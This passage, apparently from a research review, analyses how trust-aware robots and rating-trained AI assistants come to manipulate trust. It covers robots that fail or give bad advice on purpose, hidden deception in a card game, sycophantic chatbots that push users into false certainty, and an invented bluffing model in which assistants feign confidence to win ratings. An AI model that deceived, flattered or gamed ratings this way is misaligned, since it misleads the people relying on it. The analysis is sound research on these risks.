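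Chen and colleagues then computed the best policy and compared it with a myopic one that ignored trust. The myopic robot went for the glass first because it was worth the most, and people often stopped it. The trust-POMDP robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last. Among 201 people online, those working with the trust-POMDP robot intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass. Among 20 people working with a real robot, those in the trust-POMDP group never intervened on the can and intervened 71% less often on the glass. The human-robot team's total reward was significantly higher with the trust-POMDP policy in both experiments.

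The robot in these experiments never failed, so any extra reliance was deserved. The experiments show that a policy can overcome too little reliance, but they don't test whether it would prevent too much. The change in average trust also did not differ significantly between the two policies. The order in which the robot picked up the objects may explain much of the gain, since people with low trust still let it take the bottles and had seen several successes by the time it reached for the glass.

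Using easy tasks to build people's trust before a hard one would be deceptive if the robot were bad at the hard one. Chen and colleagues simulated this case using the trust model they had learned from human data. They gave the robot a 90% chance of dropping the glass, cut the reward for clearing a bottle to 0.3, and allowed the robot to fail on purpose.

Under the best policy, the robot first reaches for the can to test the person's trust. If the person intervenes, trust is probably low already, and the robot goes on to the glass without failing on purpose. If the person lets it continue, the robot deliberately drops the bottles so that the person is likely to step in when it reaches for the glass. Dropping three bottles loses at most 0.9 in reward. Letting the robot try the glass loses 7.8 on average (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8), while taking over loses nothing. Dropping the bottles therefore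 raises the expected reward if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to take over on the glass.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues computed a policy that maximised trust. It reached for the glass immediately, because trust is lowest at the start, when the person is most likely to take over and so not see the robot fail. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the trust-maximising policy averaged −1.65 and the performance-maximising policy −1.36. Maximising trust did worse because it also led people to let the robot handle a glass it would probably drop.

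The deliberate failures make the person's reliance on the robot to handle the glass better calibrated, but they do so by misleading the person into thinking the robot is clumsy with bottles. They work only because the model has a single trust value for all objects, a simplification that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Their robot arm couldn't speak, but one that could might just warn the person that it tends to drop glasses.

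### When lowering trust pays

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, changed the trust-behaviour part of the model and got a robot that gives bad advice on purpose. In their simulation, a robot and a person search 15 sites in a town for threats. The robot scans each site first and advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear. The person has a rough intelligence report on each site, and the robot's scan is usually more accurate. With health counted in full and time at a fifth of its value, the costs are:

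| | Person wears gear | Person goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Threat present | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

Wearing the gear gives a higher average reward when the chance of a threat is above about 47%. Because this threshold is close to 50%, the best advice for the mission is almost always the advice most likely to prove right, and the reward itself gives little incentive to mislead.

The trust dynamics come from *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020). Trust follows a Beta distribution over values between 0 and 1, where the parameter α adds up the person's good experiences with the robot and β adds up the bad ones. (The 2021 paper's update equation swaps these labels, but its results use α for successes.) Average trust is α/(α + β). Each success adds 10 to α and each failure adds 20 to β, because people react more strongly to failures.

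With α = 50 and β = 100, for example, trust is 0.33. A success raises it to 60/160 = 0.375, and a failure lowers it to 50/170 = 0.29. As the totals grow, each new experience moves trust less. Because failures count double, trust settles below the robot's actual success rate. A robot that is right 90% of the time adds an average of 9 to α and 2 to β per site, so trust approaches 9/11, or 82%. At 67% accuracy, trust approaches only 50%.

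Guo and colleagues compared two models of how people act when they distrust a robot's advice. In both, the person follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust. In the disuse model, a person who doesn't follow the advice ignores it and relies on the intelligence report. In the reverse psychology model, they do the opposite of what the robot recommends.

If people do the opposite of what the robot recommends when they distrust it, the robot can use low trust to steer them. At a trust of 0.33, good advice leads to the better choice a third of the time, and bad advice leads to it two thirds of the time. The robot therefore gives bad advice whenever trust is below one half, even at the last site, where it has no later sites to plan for.

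A longer horizon also gives the robot a reason to lower trust further. When trust is exactly 0.5, the robot has no influence on average, because people are as likely to defy it as to obey it. It can steer people more reliably as trust moves away from 0.5 in either direction. A failure moves trust further than a success does, so near the midpoint the robot gains influence fastest by giving bad advice and being seen to be wrong. From (75, 75), for example, a success raises trust to 0.53 and a failure lowers it to 0.44.

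Under the disuse model, this incentive disappears. Bad advice does harm when the person follows it and gains nothing when they don't, so the robot gives its honest recommendation and places more value on higher trust. This result depends on the robot treating its own scan as the truth when it plans. When Guo and colleagues had it treat the intelligence report as more reliable than the scan, it valued low trust instead and left people to their own judgement. A robot that overestimated its own accuracy would therefore try to gain trust it didn't deserve, even if its reward depended only on the mission.

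Guo and colleagues then simulated 10,000 complete missions for each combination of what the robot assumed and what people did. With an accurate robot and initial trust of 0.33, the averages were:

| Robot assumes that distrustful people | Distrustful people actually | Mission reward | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the opposite | Do the opposite | −768 | 0.22 |
| Ignore the advice | Do the opposite | −878 | 0.48 |
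| Do the opposite | Ignore the advice | −809 | 0.22 |
| Ignore the advice | Ignore the advice | −711 | 0.48 |

The final trust figures also indicate how often the robot gave bad advice. Threat probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so honest advice based on a good scan is right about three quarters of the time. Over 15 sites, this raises trust from 0.33 to 0.48, as in the table. Bad advice at every site would be right only a quarter of the time and would lower trust to 0.21. A final trust of 0.22 therefore suggests that the robot gave bad advice at almost every site.

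Manipulation raised the mission reward by 110 points when people did the opposite of advice they distrusted. When people ignored that advice instead, the same policy lowered the reward by 98 points and left the robot with less than half the trust an honest robot would have earned. Whether manipulation helps therefore depends on how people respond to advice they distrust. Guo and colleagues cite psychological research in which people used reverse psychology on each other, but their own study had no human participants. A recommendation also has a clear opposite only when there are two options. Someone who distrusts a chatbot's career advice has no single opposite to choose, so ignoring the advice seems more likely.

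The simulation also doesn't let people stop using a robot that keeps misleading them, though Guo and colleagues expect that they might. The simulated person stays for all 15 sites however often the robot is wrong. If people could leave, the robot would have to weigh the risk of losing them against the influence it gains by driving their trust down.

### The price of a trust bonus

To correct the behaviour, Guo and colleagues added a bonus to the mission reward R at each site k:

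trust-seeking reward = R + λ(k) if the recommendation matches what is at the site

with λ(k) = 80/(1 + e^(0.5k))

The bonus is worth about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and almost nothing at the fifteenth. The robot therefore has an incentive to earn trust early, when there is still time to use it, while its later choices depend mainly on the mission reward.

With low initial trust, an accurate robot and people who do the opposite, the bonus raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 and lowered the mission reward from −768 to −833. Guo and colleagues describe the manipulation as corrected, but the robot probably still gave bad advice in many missions, particularly towards the end. Final trust was barely above its starting value of 0.33, and only halfway between the manipulative robot's 0.22 and the honest robot's 0.48. The paper's maps of the optimal policy do show honest advice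 in most states when several sites remain.

Honesty lowered the reward substantially only when people already distrusted the robot. When trust started at 0.67, the bonus lowered the reward from −798 to −801 and raised final trust from 0.60 to 0.63.

A developer who uses such a bonus has to decide how much task reward to give up for it. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) sets the size of the bonus so that this loss stays within a chosen limit. In a similar simulated search mission, the robot still reversed its advice once trust fell below a threshold when the limit was zero, but it gave the honest recommendation at more levels of trust when the limit was 30 points.

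### When the robot's goal differs from the person's

In all of these models, the person and the robot want the same outcome. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) drops this assumption. In this paper, a person who trusts the robot assumes that it acts only to get its task done and never to influence what they believe about it. This is a narrower meaning of trust than expecting the robot to be helpful.

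In their example, a robot and a person set a table over two rounds. Each can carry up to two plates per round, but they can't both carry plates at the same time. Both want more plates on the table but would prefer the other to carry them. The person doesn't know how hard carrying is for the robot. If the person knew, the robot would carry two plates in each round, for a reward of 2.4 to the robot and 4 to the person. With a trusting person, the robot does better by carrying one plate and then stopping. The person concludes that carrying must be hard for the robot and brings two plates in the second round. The robot's reward rises to 2.8, and the person's falls to 2.

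A more suspicious person considers that the robot may be faking its weakness. If they also start out fairly sure that carrying is easy for the robot, one plate isn't enough to persuade them otherwise, and the robot carries all four. If they start out very unsure, the trick works on them too, so suspicion alone doesn't protect people who know little about the robot.

This kind of influence can benefit both sides. In a second simulation, a robot and a person pushed a table towards a goal, and the robot first pulled it the wrong way to make the person take over. The total cost was lower for both of them than when the robot simply pushed towards the goal.

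Losey and Sadigh also tested the idea on ten people, who each worked with a robot to balance a pole on a moving cart on a screen. The robot's objective was to keep the pole upright, but also to get the person to do more of the work. A robot that knocked the pole off balance at the start got people to contribute more, though the pole spent less time upright. Asked whether the robot's goal was to keep the pole upright, people gave an average of 3.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.60 for a robot that always helped. They were wrong about the robot that unbalanced the pole, yet they reported understanding it about as well as the other one. The study shows that people can misread such behaviour, but not that an optimiser would have found the strategy, because the researchers wrote it by hand, based on their model. They see a use for the strategy in rehabilitation, where too much help from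 a robot can hold patients back.

Driving involves a sharper conflict of interest. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian et al., 2026) studies a self-driving car that repeatedly merges in front of the same human driver. The hidden state is the driver's belief about whether the car will give way. Once drivers learn that it will, they stop letting it in. An influence-seeking controller therefore behaves unpredictably to keep them cautious, while a transparent one makes its intentions easy to read. An adaptive controller switches to influence when its merges start to fail or the driver seems to expect it to give way.

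Thirty people drove against all three controllers in a simulator, with 20 merges each. Median trust was 5 out of 7 for the transparent controller, which drivers could predict, 3 for the adaptive one and 2 for the influence-seeking one. The adaptive controller held drivers back about as well as the influence-seeking one and lost somewhat less trust. With real people, then, more influence over behaviour came with less trust, whereas in the table-clearing model more trust gave the robot more room to act.

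### Bad advice that nobody discovers

In Guo and colleagues' study, the search always reveals whether the robot's recommendation was right. Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi's *ToP-ToM* (2023) simulates a card game in which the player never discovers some of the bad advice. An opponent lays cards face down and declares what they are, and the player decides whether to accuse the opponent of cheating. A robot that knows the truth advises the player. The cards are turned over only after an accusation, so the player's trust in the robot changes only then.

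When trust is low, the player does the opposite of what the robot advises. If the opponent is honest, the robot can advise an accusation. The player correctly stays silent, and because the cards remain face down, never learns that the advice was bad. If the opponent is cheating, the robot has to advise silence to get the player to accuse. The player then sees from the cards that the robot was wrong and trusts it less.

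Yu and colleagues trained policies on 8,000 simulated games with three different rewards. One counted only the team's performance, another added a bonus for trust at all times, and their proposed reward, ToP-ToM, added the bonus only when trust was below one half. They counted how often bad advice to a distrustful player produced the choice that the robot was steering towards:

| Reward | Bad advice that the cards exposed | Bad advice that stayed hidden | Right decisions at low trust | Right decisions overall |
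|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team performance only | 3,484 | 454 | 73% | 74% |
| Trust bonus at all times | 1,338 | 1,547 | 54% | 68% |
| Trust bonus when trust is low | 192 | 1,468 | 42% | 63% |
| None (random advice) | Not given | Not given | 53% | 61% |

The trust bonus nearly eliminated bad advice that would be exposed, but more than tripled bad advice that would stay hidden. Yu and colleagues consider this a good balance, because hidden reverse psychology helps the team without reducing trust. But the player's trust then no longer tracks the quality of the advice, which hurt the team badly. At low trust, players advised by the ToP-ToM policy did worse than players who got random advice.

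The counts may overstate how precisely the policy targets its deception. A robot that told distrustful players to accuse more often, regardless of the cards, would also give less bad advice that was exposed and more that stayed hidden. Either way, the reward didn't penalise bad advice that left trust intact. The same gap arises when raters see only part of an assistant's work, as in Lang and colleagues' analysis.

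### Asking for help

The grocery robot can respond to distrust more honestly by handing over a hard object to the supervisor. Mangalindan and colleagues estimated that such a request for help turns low trust into high trust 13% of the time. They suggest that people see the robot as careful. But the estimate has an uncertainty of 17 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero.

The robot earned 3 points for a successful attempt and 1 for asking for help, lost 4 for a failed attempt, and earned nothing when the supervisor took over unasked. Under the best policy, the robot never asks for help with easy objects, and asks with hard ones when it puts the probability that trust is high below about 73%.

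That threshold hardly seems to depend on how asking affects trust, since a robot that considered only the current object would choose the same one. The robot succeeds with 75% of hard objects, so an attempt that the supervisor allows earns 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Asking earns 1 point, so an attempt is better only if the supervisor allows it more than 80% of the time. With the fitted rates of 94% and 43%, the robot must put the probability of high trust above (0.80 − 0.43)/(0.94 − 0.43), or 73%.

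In a test with 18 new participants, this policy had a median score of 84, compared with 69 for a policy that ignored trust and never asked. Participants also gave it a higher trust score afterwards (50.7 against 44.9). The requests may have raised trust directly, or people may have trusted the robot more because it attempted fewer hard objects and so failed less often.

When the robot asks for help, the supervisor also learns that the object is hard, which they need to know to calibrate their reliance. But under this policy the robot asks mainly people with low trust. It drops a quarter of the hard objects it attempts, whoever is watching, and a supervisor with high trust gets no warning. This happens because a trusting supervisor's permission yields more reward than a request for help. A policy designed for calibration would have the robot ask whenever it was likely to fail, regardless of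 how much the person trusted it.

### What separates manipulation from calibration

A short calculation brings out what drives these different policies. Let t be the probability that the person follows the robot, q the robot's chance of being right, and h the chance that the person gets it right when they don't follow. With honest advice, the chance of a right decision is

tq + (1 − t)h

A small increase in t changes this by q − h per unit. A task reward therefore favours more trust when the robot is more accurate than the alternative and less trust when it is less accurate. This explains why Chen and colleagues' robot built trust when it handled glasses well and lowered trust when it was likely to drop them.

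Whether the same reward also favours honest advice depends on h. If distrustful people ignore the advice, the robot's recommendation doesn't change h. If they do the opposite of what the robot recommends, it can raise h by giving bad advice, as in Guo and colleagues' simulation.

A task reward doesn't produce calibrated reliance even when the robot's advice is honest, because it favours complete trust whenever the robot is more accurate than the person alone. To rely on the robot only when it is right, people need a signal that differs between when it is right and when it is wrong, such as a request for help or an honest statement of confidence. A policy that only adjusts the overall level of trust can't provide that signal.

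The formula also assumes that the robot gains only from a right decision. Losey and Sadigh's robot also gains from the person's effort, and it misleads people who would have made good decisions with accurate information. Even a shared goal doesn't ensure honesty, since the robot that drops bottles on purpose deceives the person to serve their interests.

All of these robots maximise task success, such as unbroken glasses, completed searches or successful merges, and a few also receive a bonus for trust. None is rewarded for the person's rating. The models therefore support part of the third claim about assistants, that an optimiser which looks ahead will change trust when doing so raises its reward. They don't establish that ratings would favour more trust than the assistant deserves. In the table-clearing model, over-reliance leads to a broken glass, which lowers the reward. This check weakens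 if the reward is satisfaction and the person never learns of the mistake.

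## When maximising satisfaction over time favours over-reliance

The small model below illustrates how rewarding an assistant for ratings instead of task success affects its choice between candour and false confidence. Its numbers are invented, and it does not come from a published study.

### Bluffing and flagging

Suppose a user asks a hard question, and the assistant's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. The assistant can bluff by giving the answer with full confidence, or flag by giving the same answer with a warning that it may be wrong. Users rate a bluff 1, or 0 if they find an error before rating it. They rate a flagged answer 0.6 whether or not they find an error.

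Trust is a number between 0 and 1. It rises by 0.1 when a bluff seems to have succeeded and falls by 0.2 when the user finds an error, even if this happens long after the rating. A flag leaves it unchanged.

Let d₁ be the share of errors that users find before rating and d₂ the share that they ever find, so d₂ is at least as large as d₁. Half of all bluffs are wrong, so a bluff's average rating is 1 − 0.5·d₁, which beats a flag's by 0.4 − 0.5·d₁. On average, a bluff changes trust by 0.1 × (1 − 0.5·d₂) − 0.2 × 0.5·d₂, or 0.1 − 0.15·d₂. If v is what one unit of trust adds to the future ratings that training counts, then

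advantage of bluffing = 0.4 − 0.5·d₁ + v · (0.1 − 0.15·d₂)

If users find 10% of errors before rating and never find the rest, bluffing has an advantage of 0.35 + 0.085·v. The advantage is positive even if training gives no weight to the future (v = 0), and a longer horizon increases it because 95% of bluffs seem to users to succeed and so build trust.

If users find 10% of errors before rating but 90% eventually, bluffing's advantage over flagging is 0.35 − 0.035·v. Bluffing still scores higher if training ignores the future (v = 0), but flagging scores higher once v exceeds 10.

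Bluffing leaves users much worse off when errors stay hidden. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to users, an error they miss is worth −2, and an error they catch is worth 0. After a flag they check, which subtracts 0.3 and always gives them the right answer. If users catch 10% of errors, a bluff is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.45 × 2 = −0.4 on average, and a flag is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Bluffing is rated 0.35 higher, although it leaves users 1.1 worse off. This is over-reliance, because users act on answers that are right only half the time.

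### What future trust is worth

The size of v depends on how much trust adds to a rating, how long a change in trust lasts and how many later ratings count. If a full unit of trust adds 0.5 to each later rating, v reaches 10 when training counts 20 later ratings at full weight. But if a tenth of any change in trust wears off before each later rating, even an endless series of ratings brings v to only 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5. The assistant then bluffs however long the horizon, even though users eventually find 90% of its errors, because their lost trust recovers too quickly.

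Trust might also lower later ratings by raising expectations, which would make v negative. When users find only 10% of errors, flagging would produce more satisfaction over time if v were below about −4.1.

If training scores each reply separately, as InstructGPT's did, v is zero in theory. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives a reason to doubt that it stays zero in practice. The paper calls an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, and revealed if the learner would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and experience. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. Scoring replies separately hides the incentive to build trust but doesn't remove it, so a change to the training method can reveal it.

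One test uses a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward now and raises it in the next round, much like earning trust. An agent that counts only the current reward should therefore always defect. Agents trained with simple learning methods mostly did, but agents often cooperated under population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This selection step compares results after many rounds, so it favours learners whose earlier moves led to later gains.

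Krueger and colleagues then applied population-based training to a simulated news recommender, and users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further. Because they had built the simulation so that recommendations always shift users somewhat, it shows that selection can speed up such a shift, but not how much real recommenders change people. The earlier caution about developers who keep their best-performing version is based on the same kind of selection.

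They also tried context swapping, which rotates learners among copies of the environment so that none stays long enough to benefit from its own investments. For an assistant, this would mean moving users between versions before any version could benefit from the trust it had built. Context swapping worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated recommender.

In the bluffing model, trust changes but users always object to an error they know about. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the standard itself change. Their reward depends on the user's current cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the user evaluates an action. An optimiser that adds up the evaluations given at each moment maximises

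R(action 1, judged in state 1) + R(action 2, judged in state 2) + …

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's original self rates this at −100, but the converted Bob rates each further exposure at +100. Over two steps the total is zero, and over any longer horizon converting him maximises total satisfaction. In another example, closer to how people use AI assistants, Alice asks for help with eating healthily, and the assistant earns more satisfaction by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging better habits. She ends up truly satisfied, so asking her later wouldn't reveal a problem.

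Carroll and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to influence the user, but a shorter one can create other incentives to do so. Shortening the horizon isn't a safe fix in the bluffing model either, because when users eventually find 90% of errors, only the short-sighted optimiser bluffs.

A developer could instead fix the reward at the user's initial preferences. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences, the policy that maximises this reward will show him conspiracy theories indefinitely. Training on user ratings probably combines both problems, because the reward model stays fixed during a training run and the next reward model is trained on ratings from users the previous assistant has already influenced.

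The formula also doesn't distinguish harmful influence from education. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence seems welcome. One example would be a reluctant pupil who comes to love mathematics. They compared eight possible objectives for AI systems whose users' preferences change. Each one either rewarded influence that users might not want or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the best policy.

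### The reputation argument

A common reply is that companies' concern for their reputation prevents deception. Companies depend on returning users, so a company that looks further ahead has more to lose when a user finds an error. On this view, deception comes from short-sighted training, and optimising satisfaction over a longer period should make assistants more honest.

The bluffing model supports this when users eventually find 90% of errors and v is above 10. The argument is stronger if users leave. Suppose users find only 10% of errors, all before rating, but anyone who finds one leaves for good. Each bluff then has a 5% chance of losing the user. Setting aside any effect of trust on ratings, the expected total rating over N hard questions is 19 × (1 − 0.95ᴺ) for an assistant that always bluffs and 0.6·N for one that always flags. Bluffing gives a slightly higher total over 20 questions,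 but flagging gives a higher total over 21 or more. Reputation can therefore discourage bluffing even when most errors stay hidden, provided users leave after finding an error and have a better alternative.

*Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (Mollabagher, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) also gives an example of a long horizon being beneficial. The simulated system advises construction workers to take breaks. A worker's trust is the probability that they follow the advice. The reward counts the worker's health and the work time lost to breaks, but not the worker's opinion of the system.

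One study compared a policy that plans two steps ahead with one that learned over 30 steps. The two-step policy gave some workers no advice at first, because a break immediately reduces work time. These workers lost trust in the system and their health declined until the policy started to advise them. The 30-step policy advised them from the start. In one case this led to lower trust and worse health at first, but better results later. The 30-step policy often earned more in total, though the two-step policy sometimes matched or beat it.

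Trust increases the health recommender's reward only if it improves health or saves work time, because the reward doesn't depend on what the worker notices. However, trust in this simulation falls when a worker takes a break and recovers well, because the advice looks unnecessary afterwards, and rises when the worker ignores the advice and gets worse. Rewarding a system for the worker's trust would therefore create an incentive to give warnings too late to help. The study had no human participants, so this pattern is an assumption about how workers react.

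Users who stay can also try to influence what an algorithm shows them by withholding their attention. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users whose deliberate side decides whether to engage with an item and whose impulsive side decides for how long. The algorithm maximises engagement time. If tempting content holds someone for 30 minutes and useful content for 10, they have to refuse the tempting content more than two-thirds of the time before the useful content produces more engagement. Each time they refuse, they also give up whatever enjoyment the tempting content would have brought.

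Shirali proves that this benefits only users who look far enough ahead. The others end up adapting to the algorithm's goal. Even a signal that takes slightly more effort, such as an extra click to show disapproval, greatly reduces how far ahead users need to look. A thumbs down could work as such a signal, which is a point in favour of ratings over engagement time. But in this model, users know which content is good for them, and users can't give a thumbs down to an error they haven't noticed.

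### When trust replaces checking

The reputation argument depends on users continuing to find errors at the same rate, but people who trust an assistant have less reason to check it. To add this to the bluffing model, suppose the probability that a user checks a bluff before rating is 1 minus their trust, and that users find errors only by checking. As before, checking carries a penalty of 0.3 and always yields the right answer.

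| Trust | Bluffs checked | Average rating of a bluff | Average change in trust | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.55 | −0.035 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0.65 | −0.005 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.75 | +0.025 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.85 | +0.055 | −0.14 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.95 | +0.085 | −0.38 |

As trust rises, the ratings improve and the user does worse. A flag always earns the assistant a rating of 0.6 and is worth 0.7 to the user, so bluffing earns a better immediate rating once trust is above 0.2. Once trust is above one-third, bluffing also raises trust on average, so the user checks even less.

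A long-sighted optimiser therefore does best by being honest at first. While trust is low, the assistant flags hard questions and earns trust by answering easy ones correctly. If a correct easy answer also adds 0.1 to trust, two of them raise a user's trust from 0.2 to 0.4, and bluffing is the better strategy from then on. During this early period, the assistant behaves just like an honest one protecting a good reputation.

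Chance also has a large effect, so the same assistant can leave some users sceptical and others almost completely trusting. A user at 0.5, for example, has a 25% chance of catching an error on the next hard question, which would lower them to 0.3 and make them check more. The trusting users give higher ratings, although the sceptical ones have reason to complain.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often and studies how users and developers adapt to each other. Some users always adopt a product without checking, and some never adopt it. Others start by checking every round, and some of them check only occasionally after three rounds with the same result. Developers can either make a product safe at an extra cost of 0.5 per round or risk a penalty.

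In the paper's main example, adoption is worth 4 per round to the developer, the penalty is 0.1 and the relationship lasts ten rounds. A safe product then earns 3.5 per round. An unsafe one earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, but only 0.39 from one who checks and leaves after the first round. If everyone starts by adopting, the unsafe product is more profitable only when more than about 89% of users never check, so a small minority who check can protect the rest.

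This protection tends to weaken once all developers are safe, because users who don't check avoid the cost of checking and do better than those who do. In simulations where users copied successful strategies, developers stayed safe when the cost of checking was low. At a cost of 0.5, the population cycled between safe and unsafe periods. At a cost of 1, most users stopped checking, developers switched to unsafe products, and users then abandoned the products. Bashir and colleagues conclude that lasting safety and wide adoption require penalties larger than the cost of safety, and a checking cost low enough for users to check at least occasionally.

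Each developer in this model is either always safe or always unsafe towards a given user. None can follow the most profitable policy in the bluffing model, which is to behave well until the user stops checking and then become unsafe. An assistant that adapts to each user could do this, so this model probably overstates how well checking protects people. But its developers also face fines, which a model based on ratings alone leaves out.

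Over-reliance can also spread without any change in the assistant. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 people who can solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. They learn how good the AI really is only by verifying its answers, and accepting them unchecked leaves a weaker and overly favourable impression. In one version, people also become more inclined to accept answers unchecked when they see others doing so.

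For a poor AI on hard tasks, raising this social effect from zero to its highest setting reduced verification from 29% of choices to 0.2%. The over-reliance score, which counts an unchecked answer fully if it is wrong and as half if it is partly correct, rose from 0.30 to 0.52. The AI's quality did not change, so the increase came entirely from what people learned and saw.

Biswas tested remedies at a moderate level of social influence:

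| Condition | Verification | Loss compared with the best choices |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 4% | 0.22 |
| Cheaper checking | 12% | 0.24 |
| Weaker social influence | 17% | 0.20 |
| Strongly visible verification by others | 100% | 0.07 |

Making checking easier had the smallest effect of the remedies. This seems to contradict Bashir and colleagues, but the two models treat checking differently. In Biswas's model, checking helps only the person who does it, and the social pull towards unchecked use remains. In Bashir and colleagues' model, checking also changes what developers build, so a modest amount can benefit everyone. The remedies' relative effects also depend on how strongly each was applied, and the visibility remedy was applied strongly.

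### Errors that users can't detect

An attentive user can still miss an error if all their information comes from the assistant. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly to judge whether a claim is true, such as that vaccines are safe. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot draws two pieces of evidence and reports one. Each piece has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.

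In a fixed share of rounds, the chatbot replies sycophantically, giving whatever reply best supports the opinion the user just stated, even if it has to invent the evidence. In the rest, it replies impartially, picking a piece of evidence at random. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of the false view.

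A user who believes the chatbot is impartial multiplies the odds of a side being true by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for each reply that supports it. Starting from even odds, they reach 99% confidence after 12 more replies for one side than for the other. With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became this confident in the false side. Even 10% sycophancy made it significantly more common, and with constant sycophancy it happened in half of all conversations.

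Restricting the chatbot to true evidence reduced these failures but didn't eliminate them. When the user states the false view, a chatbot that can choose between two true facts will have at least one that supports that view 64% of the time (1 − 0.6² = 0.64), whereas an impartial chatbot supports it only 40% of the time. Every reply would pass a fact-check, so d₂ in the bluffing model would be close to zero.

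They also simulated users who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic and who estimate how sycophantic it is as they go. These users did much better, and heavy sycophancy was easy for them to detect. But their rate of false certainty was still significantly above the impartial baseline when 10–50% of replies were sycophantic. They were more vulnerable when the chatbot could report only true evidence than when it could invent some, perhaps because selective reporting is harder to detect.

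This weakens the reputation argument, because a penalty for detected sycophancy falls mostly on chatbots that flatter constantly. Training could settle on moderate, factually accurate sycophancy that avoids detection. This is an inference, since the chatbot in this model follows fixed rules and isn't trained. It supports only the user's current opinion, and false certainty builds up even though the chatbot doesn't plan to change the user's beliefs over time. Unlike the simulated users, real users can ask a friend or read a newspaper.

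Some users might judge an assistant by how well it agrees with them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, call the result a trust trap. Their model follows a user's values, an assistant's picture of those values, and the values that would serve the user best in a changing environment. The probability of using the assistant is

P(use) = exp(−γ · (distance between the user's values and the assistant's picture)²)

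This formula has no term for the environment. A user and an assistant that agree with each other can both lose touch with reality, and the user will have no reason to stop using the assistant.

The model has an exact solution when there is one user and the environment changes at a steady rate. At the paper's default settings, the assistant's pull towards the user's past values doubles the user's lag behind the environment, from 20 steps' worth of change to 40. The gap between user and assistant stays at 10 steps' worth of change, however strong the pull is. When the environment changes at the default 0.002 per step and γ = 5, a user with this gap has a 99.8% chance of using the assistant. Usage data would therefore show a satisfied user but not the doubled lag.

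Tomašev and colleagues also include a sycophancy index between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the gap the assistant hides from the user. At a gap of 0.5, use falls to 29% without sycophancy but stays at 78% with an index of 0.8. The assistant causes the lag by imitating the user's past, without any reward for satisfaction. The model also assumes that each environment has one best set of values, which makes "falling behind" easier to define than it would be for a real person's politics or religion.

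### Which policy wins

None of these published models rewards an assistant with ratings while letting users check less as they trust it more. The bluffing model does, but only with invented numbers. For fixed rates of finding errors and any v of zero or more, the formula gives:

| Errors that users find | Policy with the higher reward | Effect of a longer horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than two-thirds, ever | Bluffing | Bluffing wins by more |
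| More than two-thirds eventually, but fewer than 80% before rating | Bluffing if v is below (0.4 − 0.5·d₁)/(0.15·d₂ − 0.1), flagging if it is above | Can change the winner from bluffing to flagging |
| More than 80% before rating | Flagging | Flagging wins by more |

The rail-pass question from earlier belongs in the middle row. The user learns nothing before rating and everything the next morning, so d₁ is 0, d₂ is 1, and flagging is the better policy once v exceeds 8. Code that crashes as soon as the user runs it belongs in the bottom row. Advice on a family quarrel probably belongs in the top row, where candour is not the better policy at any horizon unless users who do catch an error leave. Experiments are needed to show whether training real language models produces these policies.

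Collecting ratings later can move a question down the table. If users eventually find 90% of errors and rate only after that, d₁ rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and flagging scores higher than bluffing at every v. Flagging would also score higher without any delay if users rated an honest warning above 0.95, the average rating for a bluff when they catch 10% of errors.

The boundaries also depend on how often the assistant is right. If its confident answers are right with probability q, the average change in trust from a bluff becomes 0.1 − 0.3·(1 − q)·d₂. This is positive when q is above two-thirds, even if users eventually find every error. Since a bluff also gets the higher rating, bluffing then scores higher than flagging at every v. Users can still be better off with a flag. At 80% accuracy, with users catching 10% of errors in time, a bluff is worth 0.44 to them and a flag 0.7.

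## Experiments that train models on simulated user ratings

The bluffing model describes an ideal optimiser's best policy, which a real training run may never find. Williams and colleagues tested what real training finds by optimising language models for ratings from simulated users. They released the work in November 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that was small even then. Meta had already trained it for safety, and in most of the tests its behaviour was almost entirely acceptable at the start.

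### The training loop

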